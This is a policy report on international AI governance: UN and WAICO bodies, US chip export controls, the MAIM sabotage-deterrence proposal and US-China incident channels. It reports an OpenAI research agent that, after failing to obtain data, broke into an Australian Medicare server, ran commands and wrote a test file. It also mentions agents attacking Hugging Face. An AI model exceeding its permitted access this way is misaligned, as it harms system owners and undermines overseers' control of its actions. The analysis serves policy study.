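| Controlling the deployment of risky systems | 5 |

Twice as many countries have stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies as for warning each other and practising together. This is not surprising, since a country can send a diplomat to a conference even if it has nobody on duty at night to receive a warning. By these criteria, the US-Chinese incident channel would earn a B once the two governments signed it, and could count towards an A only after an exercise.

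The figure of seven could be too low, because the researchers relied on public evidence up to 31 August 2026 and treated a missing record as a "no". A confidential arrangement between two intelligence services, for example, would not appear. The worldwide share is probably smaller than seven in 24, however, because thirteen of the countries rated have high incomes, and the study found such countries better prepared overall. The researchers also left out military AI, and they ask readers not to treat the study as a ranking.

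### Checks, disputes and breaches

None of the nine bodies may enter a data centre or examine a model against its owner's will. They also have few means of resolving disagreements between states. For example, Sytnik notes that members of WAICO are to settle disputes by consultation and that the agreement does not provide for compulsory arbitration.

Breaches that threaten peace would go to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. But the United States and China, the two countries that lead AI development, can each veto action against themselves, as can Britain, France and Russia.

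Australia could raise the intrusion at the next session of the Global Dialogue, in May 2027, or suggest that the International Network test models for this behaviour. If it wants an explanation or compensation, it has to ask OpenAI or the American government directly. Australia will probably get an answer because it is an American ally, but a country without such ties might not.

### What AI company heads told the Security Council

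The Security Council first met on AI in 2023, when China said that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. France convened another meeting on 23 September 2026, and this time Bengio and the heads of three AI companies spoke.

Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of AI systems. He also wanted rapid incident reporting and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share newly found weaknesses, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). In his view, companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can monitor it and keep it safe.

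Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that he also wanted common standards for testing models, better verification and an international system for reporting serious incidents. He promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required, but said the risks were bigger than any one company.

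Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. He asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing such incidents. But dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reported that he thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", the gap between a few companies or countries and everyone else. Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, which the US-Chinese channel also lacks.

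As the press reported them, these proposals cover rules, information and checks, but not what should happen when a state refuses to comply. The speakers also had their own interests. Common standards would bind OpenAI's and Anthropic's competitors too, and Delangue recommended open-source models, which his company hosts. These interests do not make their advice wrong, and a reporting system would expose their own failures as well as others'.

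The governments disagreed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that it should help countries build expertise at home rather than "establishing a global regulatory scheme". The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted states to write common rules under the UN. Russia's delegate wanted each state to set its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation.

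### The case for one institution open to all

China argues that every country should have a say in a technology that will affect all of them. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI development should be a symphony of international cooperation, not a solo effort by one country, as La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026) reported. He also warned against stretching the idea of national security too far, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. He had American export controls on advanced chips in mind. In Beijing's view, if a few rich states both write the safety rules and decide who may buy the chips, they can use safety as a reason to keep others behind. Chinese officials therefore insist that a global body give development and security equal weight.

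There is also a safety argument for a framework centred on the UN. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), which proposes one, points out that AI risks cross borders and that no country can keep them out with its own laws. If only 20 countries followed a set of rules, a developer who disliked them could move to another country, and an AI agent that escaped there could still attack a hospital in any of the 20.

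Smaller states have more immediate reasons to want a universal body. The UN panel found that many of them depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or adapt. In the Security Council's 2025 debate, Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary rules. A country with no AI law and no testing institute has little to offer a group of experts, so it is unlikely to be invited to join one. In a universal body it has a seat by right, and it can ask for training or for a warning when something goes wrong.

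The UN already has 193 members, so a new organisation needs a justification beyond wide membership. Sytnik argues that the UN gives states a place to agree on principles but cannot supply chips, cloud capacity or rights to use models. WAICO promises to train specialists, run joint projects and connect countries that need AI with those that can provide it.

### Whether such a body would be slow, political or powerless

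The UN's timetable supports the complaint about speed. The Global Dialogue met for two days in 2026 and will meet for two more in May 2027. Its new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also lead consultations on which areas of AI governance deserve priority, in time for a UN review in September 2027. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the first co-chairs found states still disagreed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. The UN panel reports that the complexity of the tasks AI can do has been doubling every few months. The panel published its first findings within four months of its first meeting, so scientists can evidently work at that pace under the UN, but getting 193 governments to agree takes longer.

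It is hard to keep politics out of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He describes the balance between the two as fragile and says institutions that fail to keep it lose their authority. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that the panel's work can be purely scientific, because questions such as how a state should attract private investment in AI are political. He also thinks the UN's plan to spread AI quickly would make poor countries more dependent on the large companies whose power the panel criticises.

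WAICO is more exposed to political influence than the UN. China hosts the headquarters and is the official keeper of the agreement. Sytnik, who is not hostile to the project, points out that equal votes in the council do not guarantee equal influence over the proposals that reach it. The agreement does not limit the share of the budget one donor may provide, and it creates no permanent body of independent scientists. Washington is also applying pressure and, according to Sytnik, has drafted a warning that states joining WAICO could lose their place in Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance. Kazakhstan belongs to both, so it may be the first case to show whether Washington will act on the warning.

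The most serious objection to a universal body is that it lacks power over the leading states. No member of the G7 or the European Union has joined WAICO. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. The Business Times argues that WAICO can still shape how the world uses AI without formal authority, which is plausible if dozens of countries train their officials and buy their systems according to its standards. But that influence would reach ministries in Jakarta or Islamabad well before it reached AI laboratories in San Francisco.

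Countries with ties to both sides could in principle carry standards from one group to the other. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examined about two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 and found that collaboration between American and Chinese researchers fell increasingly below the level their output would predict. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel were drawing closer to both countries. The first five belong to the G7 or the EU, so none of those five is a member of WAICO.

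## The case for keeping a lead and refusing common rules

The American officials and writers who want to keep a lead and refuse common rules believe that advanced AI will determine how much power a country has, that a rival would break or exploit any agreement, and that the leading country's best protection is its strength. They can still favour talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, one of the clearest advocates of keeping the lead, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China.

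### Why a leader might refuse to sign

Suppose country A is a year ahead of country B, and the two agree to stop training larger AI systems for a year. A stops, but B continues in a data centre that A does not know about, and A may find out only when B puts the finished system to use. A could accept that risk if AI mattered about as much as car manufacturing, but not if AI decides which country can defend itself.

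B might also gain without cheating. It could spend the year studying A's published work and building power stations and chip factories, so that A's lead would be smaller when training resumed.

Advocates also argue that a large lead leaves time for safety work. A developer that is a year ahead can spend six months checking whether its system obeys people and still finish first, while one that is two weeks ahead cannot. The lead only improves safety if the developer spends the time this way, and a developer that fears losing may not.

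Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this view in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024. He compared a lead of a year or more in superintelligence to the technological edge the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He thought a treaty between close rivals would be unstable because either could break out of it and race for a decisive advantage. But he wanted the United States, once it was clearly winning, to offer China a deal that included a promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

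In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It wanted the government to give AI, cloud and data centre companies multiyear contracts, and their supplies the highest priority in defence procurement, whereas the original Manhattan Project was a secret military programme that built the atomic bomb.

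### The view in the Trump administration

Bessent has made the point about national power most bluntly, saying in September 2026 that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Trump has used similar warnings at home against people who want to limit data centre construction.

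In his CNBC interview of 20 November, Bessent called the lead of American laboratories the country's best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos* quoted him as saying that any AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models. This is not true as stated, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI models. Bessent made a stronger argument when he said that Chinese models had spread around the world. No agreement with Beijing could recall the copies that criminals already have, so the criminals' targets will need good defences with or without an agreement.

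Trump opposed global regulation of superintelligence (SI) at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, as quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. He called the technology "almost completely good" but conceded that it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

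Aschenbrenner expected a treaty to fail because the parties would break it, whereas Trump worries that rules would work and hold American companies back. Michael Kratsios raised an objection closer to Trump's at the UN Security Council, arguing that new international structures could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*.

The administration does cooperate with countries it regards as partners. On 15 November the United States and nine others, including India, Japan, Britain and Singapore but not China, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

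### How the chip controls work

A government that refuses common rules needs a way to keep its lead without its rival's consent. The United States mainly uses export controls, which require companies to get an American licence before sending the most advanced chips to China, or to Chinese companies anywhere else.

For several years, Chinese companies could get around US export controls on chips by renting them abroad. In October 2023 the US government barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not say whether renting out a chip's computing power counted. Companies then built data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to serve Chinese customers, and those countries became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Bessent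 argued that it made no sense to ban the sale of chips that Chinese companies could rent abroad.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from the other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, and from Macau.

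"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much calculation a set of chips can do. This is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to the combined total of data centres that share work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a Chinese company rents 400 of these chips in Malaysia and 400 in Brazil and the two sites share its workload, it is over the limit.

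| What a Chinese company wants | Before the rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To buy chips more advanced than the H200 | Not available | Not available |
| To buy H200s | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| To rent more than about 750 H100s or H200s abroad | Possible in practice | The data centre or its supplier needs a licence |
| To rent fewer than that | Possible in practice | The rental needs no licence |
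| To rent chips for recommending products or social media posts | Possible in practice | Exempt |

The rule also covers chips already in place. A data centre that was serving Chinese companies above the limit has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Without one, it may be unable to buy more chips. Exporters must keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers. BIS will judge applications case by case, so it could still approve some.

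Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the chips are for a company headquartered in the United States. BIS considers chips sent to these countries too likely to end up elsewhere. Singapore signed the American declaration on secure supply chains the day before BIS released the rule.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that without restrictions on remote access to advanced AI chips, Chinese companies could train models for designing weapons, spying on computer networks or spreading disinformation. However, its legal authority to impose these restrictions is uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside export controls, and it had backed a bill to extend its powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

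Beijing objected the next day. The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and threatened unspecified countermeasures if it persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. The Foreign Ministry spoke of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

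BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent's department was therefore drafting a restriction on China's access to computing power while he prepared to discuss AI safety with Chinese officials. That will not ease Beijing's suspicion that rich states use safety as a reason to keep others behind.

The controls also become less effective if China stops wanting American chips. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own supply, though he thought it was "probably many years behind".

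### Why other states would fear the leader

The strongest objection to this view is that an American lead becomes more dangerous to pursue as it becomes more valuable. A Chinese minister could say about the United States what Bessent said about China pulling away. If nothing else would matter once a rival had pulled ahead, China has strong reason to stop the United States from doing so, possibly by force.

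In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) reply by asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not engage in "trampling", or using a lead in AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. They doubt that AI will make such dominance possible, but a rival might still attack first if it believed otherwise. In their view, reassuring the rival would be in America's own interest, since even a war it won would be extremely costly.

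A promise alone would not be enough. In Patell and Guest's model, a state keeps its promise only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. Suppose an aggressive state would gain 100 by dominating its rival and lose 20 in reputation by breaking its promise. It would still gain 80 overall, so it would break the promise.

Spending money in advance as a sign of good faith does not help either. If the state spends 20 first, it ends up with 80 if it dominates and minus 20 if it does not. It still gains 100 by dominating, and an aggressive state would pay 20 to be left alone until it was strong enough to attack.

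AI makes both problems worse. A cost that looks large today might be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. Also, a president who means to keep the promise cannot bind a successor.

### What a restrained leader could do

The easiest measure is diplomacy. American officials could tell their rivals, publicly and often, what they intend to do with powerful AI, and point to uses that benefit everyone, such as eliminating diseases. In regular meetings, they could also learn whether their rivals believed them. But even an honest official cannot say how the country would behave once it was dominant. Patell and Guest conclude that diplomacy can support stronger measures but cannot replace them.

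The United States could also put limits on the AI itself. Developers write documents called model specifications, which describe how a system should behave, and these could require respect for other countries' sovereignty. A system trained on such a document would refuse to help plan an attack meant to destroy another state. The authors think this would send a useful signal even if the government could get around it. If no American system could ever help with trampling, rivals would have a real guarantee, but three obstacles stand in the way:

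- Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply train the refusals away.
- A rival would have to be sure that the United States had no secret data centre with an unrestricted system, which might require tracking large amounts of compute inside the country.
- A system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons.

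Limits built into the chips might be harder to remove, but the technology could take several years to develop and would not solve the problem of scientific discoveries. Making the restrictions permanent would also be risky, because people may need to change an AI system's goals to correct a dangerous mistake.

Patell and Guest's remaining proposals concern American institutions. The president could appoint people with a record of restraint, though Patell and Guest consider this weak on its own because foreign governments might not notice. The government could publish its procedures for changing a model's restrictions, which would make them slightly harder to remove. The Pentagon could tell Congress more about secret weapons derived from AI, but this might alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were close.

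Congress could also require the president to consult it before the United States strikes first, but the law's wording would matter. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-run attack on a rival's power grid might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour, so the president could have ordered it without consulting anyone under that bill. Congress would also have to close gaps in the rules on covert action, which let a president delay telling it about those operations. Such laws would likely make breaking a promise more politically damaging at home, but voters probably wouldn't punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it.

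Patell and Guest suggest that, in a more dangerous situation, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest think Washington would be very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

They expect that no single measure will reassure a rival, but that several together might, because the reassurance does not have to be complete. The rival may already doubt that dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would use it to trample others. Reassuring a rival that was sure of all three would take major policy changes and technical breakthroughs.

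Restraint is compatible with keeping a lead but hard to reconcile with refusing outside controls. To give rivals a firm guarantee, the United States would have to let them check its data centres or leave valuable chips within another country's reach. The Trump administration could make appointments and give assurances without conceding either, but Patell and Guest consider these among the weakest measures.

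## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state that cannot rely on the leader's promises could still protect itself if it were able to disable the leader's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence based on this possibility. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because a state that bids for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage its project.

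MAIM is both a prediction and a proposal. *Superintelligence Strategy* says it already describes where the AI superpowers stand, and Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* also reads it as a forecast that frightened states will stop their rivals by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes making this standoff predictable enough that nobody has to carry out the threat, and it denies calling for attacks.

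### The argument

1. If one state succeeds, the others may not survive as independent powers. A state with sole control of superintelligence would have better scientists and engineers than any human, and could develop weapons faster than anyone could respond. If it found a reliable defence against nuclear missiles, its rivals' arsenals would no longer protect them.
2. If the state fails, the others are in danger too. A government in a hurry could lose control of its system, which would then threaten every country, including that government's allies.
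3. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect.
4. They also have the means. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres that are too large and too hot to put underground easily. Protecting such a project against a powerful state would take a lot of time and money, and would slow it down.
5. Governments can work this out in advance. A state that expects its rivals to disable its bid for dominance has little reason to make one, and the same goes for the rivals.

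Because of the second step, B might want to stop A's project even if it trusted A's intentions completely. If the fifth step holds, racing alone is no longer worthwhile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race speeds up both sides' programmes, whereas mutual deterrence slows them down.

American and Chinese developers are probably only months apart, but proponents of deterrence argue that an "intelligence recursion" could put one far enough ahead to dominate the other. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines this as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's research, in which AI assists people. Suppose State A is three months ahead of State B, and both progress at the same rate until A's AI systems take over its research and work ten times as fast. Six months later, A has made five years' worth of progress at the old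 rate and B half a year's, so A's lead has grown from three months to almost five years. B would have to act early in those six months, or before they began.

### The escalation ladder

Nuclear strategists used to draw up "escalation ladders", which listed the steps by which a crisis could turn into a war, from mild to catastrophic. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar ladder for sabotage.

| Rung | What the rival does | What the target is likely to notice |
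|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out how large the project is, what it is for and how far it has got | Nothing, if the spying goes well |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly delays or spoils the work | Setbacks that could be accidents |
| Overt sabotage | Openly disables part of the project, mainly by cyberattack | A clear warning |
| Physical attack | Damages the buildings and equipment the project depends on | An armed attack on its territory |
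| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI | A conflict that could become a general war |

Suppose state B learns that state A plans to let AI systems design their own successors with hardly any human oversight. B first uses its spies to confirm this, then tells A that it regards the plan as a threat. If A continues, B secretly delays the work. If A still continues, B openly disables part of the project and explains why. A can back down at any point, knowing that the next step would be worse. But if the two states had never discussed these steps, A might mistake the open sabotage for the start of a general war and respond accordingly. The proposal is therefore to make each side's readiness to disable dangerous projects common knowledge.

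They also want states to be good enough at cyberattacks to keep physical attack as a last resort. A cyberattack can stop a project without killing anyone, whereas bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that states have often sabotaged their rivals' military projects. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Foreign spies watched that programme for years, the Stuxnet malware secretly damaged its equipment, and in June 2025 American aircraft bombed its main sites. This shows that governments do escalate from spying to covert sabotage to open attack. It is weaker evidence of what they would do to China or the United States, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

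### The likeness to nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither can gain by starting a nuclear war.

MAD only works if both sides remain vulnerable, so a defensive weapon can be destabilising. Suppose states A and B have 1,000 missiles each, and A builds a shield that can stop 50. The shield would hardly matter in a full attack by B. But if A struck first and destroyed 960 of B's missiles, the shield could stop the remaining 40. A might be tempted to strike, and B, knowing this, might fire early in a crisis or build many more missiles.

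The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited each side to two small defensive sites. A later protocol cut this to one. Both governments deliberately left most of their people undefended. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

In the analogy, a heavily fortified AI project corresponds to the missile shield. If A put its data centres beyond B's reach, it could seek dominance without fearing sabotage. B would therefore have a reason to act before the fortifications were finished, just as a nuclear power might want to act before its rival completed a shield.

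Under MAD, a state threatens to destroy a country after it has attacked, while under MAIM, a state threatens to disable a project before it is complete. A state could disable a project without ensuring its own destruction, which makes the threat easier to believe and also more likely to be carried out.

### What the standoff needs to be stable

First, the two sides have to know what would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" would be a poor threshold because it is too vague for a rival to know what to avoid. They prefer the intelligence recursion, and think disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were building the next generation entirely on their own. Less extreme cases would be harder to judge, such as one in which AI systems design and run every experiment but a person approves each one after glancing at a summary. Hendrycks and Khoja want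 governments to keep discussing such cases and to revise the thresholds as the technology changes.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want large AI data centres to be far from cities, just as the nuclear powers put many of their missile silos in sparsely populated areas. This would put fewer people in danger if the standoff led to a physical attack.

Governments would probably find the norm against hardening the most difficult to accept, because they would have to leave some of their most valuable projects open to sabotage by their main rival. The proposal still recommends enough security to keep out terrorists, but not a superpower. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could only threaten to use missiles, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

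Most data centres run services that do not threaten a rival's survival, such as chatbots, translation or film recommendations. From a satellite, they may look much like a facility that is training a superintelligence, and a state that cannot tell them apart might disable a service on which hospitals depend. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that rivals distinguish threatening projects from ordinary services, and let each other see enough to do so. It cites as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed foreign aircraft to fly over their territory and look for military preparations.

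Inspectors inside a data centre would see much more than an aircraft could, but even honest inspectors might learn how to copy the work. The paper suggests using an AI system as the inspector instead. It would examine the code on site and report only whether the project kept to the agreed limits. The paper acknowledges that this is speculative, and the means of inspection also raise technical problems.

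Finally, the standoff only works between governments that care about the consequences. A terrorist group with a large stock of chips might not be deterred by anything, so *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for states to stop chip smuggling. The broader strategy combines deterrence with non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and with economic and military competitiveness. States could keep competing in most uses of AI while deterring each other from a bid for dominance.

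### Why a threat might lead to inspections

Governments usually dislike foreign inspectors, but supporters of deterrence by sabotage think the threat could change this. Suppose state A builds a large data centre for medical research. State B can see the building and its power lines but does not know what it is for, and some of B's generals want to disable it. A now has a strong reason to let inspectors in, because they could confirm the centre's purpose and might prevent an attack. Without the threat, A would mainly see the risk of losing its secrets. B would also benefit from inspections, since it would no longer have to rely on spies who might be wrong.

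Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states would adopt verification without a pressing reason like this. If A refused every inspection and began to fortify the site, they think B would have ample confirmation of A's intentions and could justify stronger measures.

The same reasoning supports a joint off-switch. If each side can already stop the other's project by sabotage, neither gives up much by agreeing on an orderly way to stop it. The two governments could halt a project that crossed an agreed line without damaging anything, and neither would have to guess whether a sudden failure in its own project was an accident or an attack. Sabotage would remain possible if one of them refused to use the switch.

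This is the most hopeful part of the argument and the furthest from anything states have done. Under the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles, but neither gave the other a way to switch its missiles off.

### Why the authors reject a voluntary halt and a single project

A moratorium would stop AI development immediately or once systems showed certain dangerous abilities, such as hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want those very abilities. They also expect states to break a treaty that has no means of enforcement, since each would suspect the others of continuing in secret.

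Hendrycks and colleagues object to a voluntary halt, but not to limits as such. Like supporters of a verified agreement, they want to prevent a race to superintelligence and to let each side check on the other. The two groups differ mainly over what should come first. Supporters of an agreement would start with a treaty and then build the means to enforce it, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would start with the ability to stop a rival's project and expect agreements to follow.

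"Superintelligence Strategy" also opposes a single project that would give one country a monopoly on superintelligence, such as the American "Manhattan Project" that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed in 2024. Satellites would easily find such a facility, and sabotage could disable it. The plan assumes that China would wait while the United States either gained control over China or lost control of the system. If China did not wait, a project meant to make the United States secure would provoke the attack that Americans feared.

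This objection applies less to a government that only wants to stay ahead. Bessent's wish to keep the American lead is compatible with MAIM as long as the United States does not try to turn that lead into dominance. But as with the promises of restraint, China has to be able to tell whether the United States is keeping its lead or seeking dominance.

### What Hendrycks and Khoja clarified

*Superintelligence Strategy* drew much criticism, including from researchers at RAND, an American think tank, who called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, replied in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and the Center funds.

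Hendrycks and Khoja now call the comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD) only a teaching aid. MAD depends on retaliation, so a state has to know who attacked it and must still be able to strike back. Under MAIM, states sabotage a threatening project preemptively. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that MAIM can deter even if the target never learns who was responsible, because a developer that expects sabotage from somebody already has a reason to hold back. But a state that sabotages anonymously cannot tell the target to stop a particular activity as clearly as one that warns it openly, and the escalation ladder relies on open warnings.

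Hendrycks and Khoja also argued that thresholds can be somewhat vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with similarly loose limits and make them more precise through regular talks.

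One critic feared that a recursion might take days or weeks, too little time for a rival to react. Proponents of deterrence answered that most projections ranged from months to years, and that states could set an earlier threshold if it turned out to be faster, provided they had enough insight into each other's projects to enforce one.

The essay also set a lower standard for success, arguing that MAIM could be useful even if a determined state raced for superintelligence anyway. That state would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking its rivals. The essay still expressed doubt that any state would race at all costs. But it expressed only the hope that MAIM would prevent destabilising development for "some years", until states could move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. The simplest version of MAIM needs no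 treaty, while the more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

They answered the charge of coercion by describing the sabotage as self-defence, and wrote that a bid for dominance could itself count as an act of war. They admitted that few people see it this way yet, but expected opinion to change as governments came to understand the danger, adding that people in 1930 would have found mutual assured destruction absurd.

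### Whether any government has adopted it

No government is publicly known to have adopted MAIM. The Center for AI Safety urges policymakers to implement the strategy, but American policy has emphasised winning. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." A November 2025 executive order compared the urgency and ambition of the Genesis Mission, a national AI programme, to those of the Manhattan Project, according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion piece hostile to Trump. None of the four understandings between Washington and Beijing defines what kind of AI project either side would regard as a threat.

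The United States has not even declared how it would respond if another state stole or sabotaged its own AI systems. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call for such a declaration in *AI Security Priorities*. They consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who put a national AI deterrence strategy among the ten most important tasks in AI security. Under this strategy, the government would threaten sanctions and diplomatic consequences, keep its detailed plans largely secret, and publish a shorter, vaguer statement.

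Gekker and colleagues want to deter attacks on American AI projects, whereas MAIM depends on rivals being able and willing to disable a project that threatens them. The two policies would conflict unless the United States was prepared to tolerate sabotage of its own bid for dominance, and it would be odd for a government to announce that it was.

However, MAIM might not need an announcement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that threats of sabotage could become the default if AI projects are easy enough to disrupt, though it expresses great uncertainty about how likely or stable this would be. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and military cyber units already routinely spy on their rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. A government could therefore have the means of sabotage ready without ever adopting MAIM as a strategy.

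## The case for warning rivals of dangerous incidents

Governments that are ready to sabotage each other's AI projects will suspect sabotage whenever something breaks, sometimes wrongly. Supporters of an incident channel argue that even rivals who agree on nothing else would gain from telling each other, quickly and truthfully, when an AI system has done something nobody ordered. The United States and China agreed on such a channel in September 2026 but had not published procedures for it by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

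### How an accident can look like an attack

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine tried and failed to get unpublished figures from an Australian health institute. It then turned to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and found that it could run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed files, created a small test file and read it back. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the episode from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

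A security analyst who found these traces would probably suspect a spy, because an intruder who plans to come back looks at how the system is built and checks whether they can write to it. Little on the server would have shown that this intruder was only trying to finish a piece of research.

Australia is an American ally. Suppose the server had instead belonged to a Chinese ministry during a crisis over Taiwan. Officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether the American military was behind the intrusion. They might have responded with an intrusion of their own, and American officials, who knew nothing about the agent, would have taken that for an unprovoked attack.

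Washington could prevent this with a short message telling Beijing which server the agent had entered, when and through what flaw, and that the company had stopped it. Beijing could use the message without trusting Washington, because its engineers could look for the flaw and would want to close it even if they disbelieved everything else. Washington would be less likely to face retaliation for something it had not ordered.

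A warning also does not limit what either side may build, so even a government that rejects common rules, such as the Trump administration, can send one.

### From the company to the other capital

A warning would have to pass through five steps:

1. A company notices that its AI system has done something it should not have, either from its own records or because the victim complains.
2. The company reports the event to its own government.
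3. The government compares the event with a threshold that both sides have agreed on.
4. If the event is serious enough, a named office contacts its counterpart in the other country.
5. The receiver checks the information against its own systems and replies.

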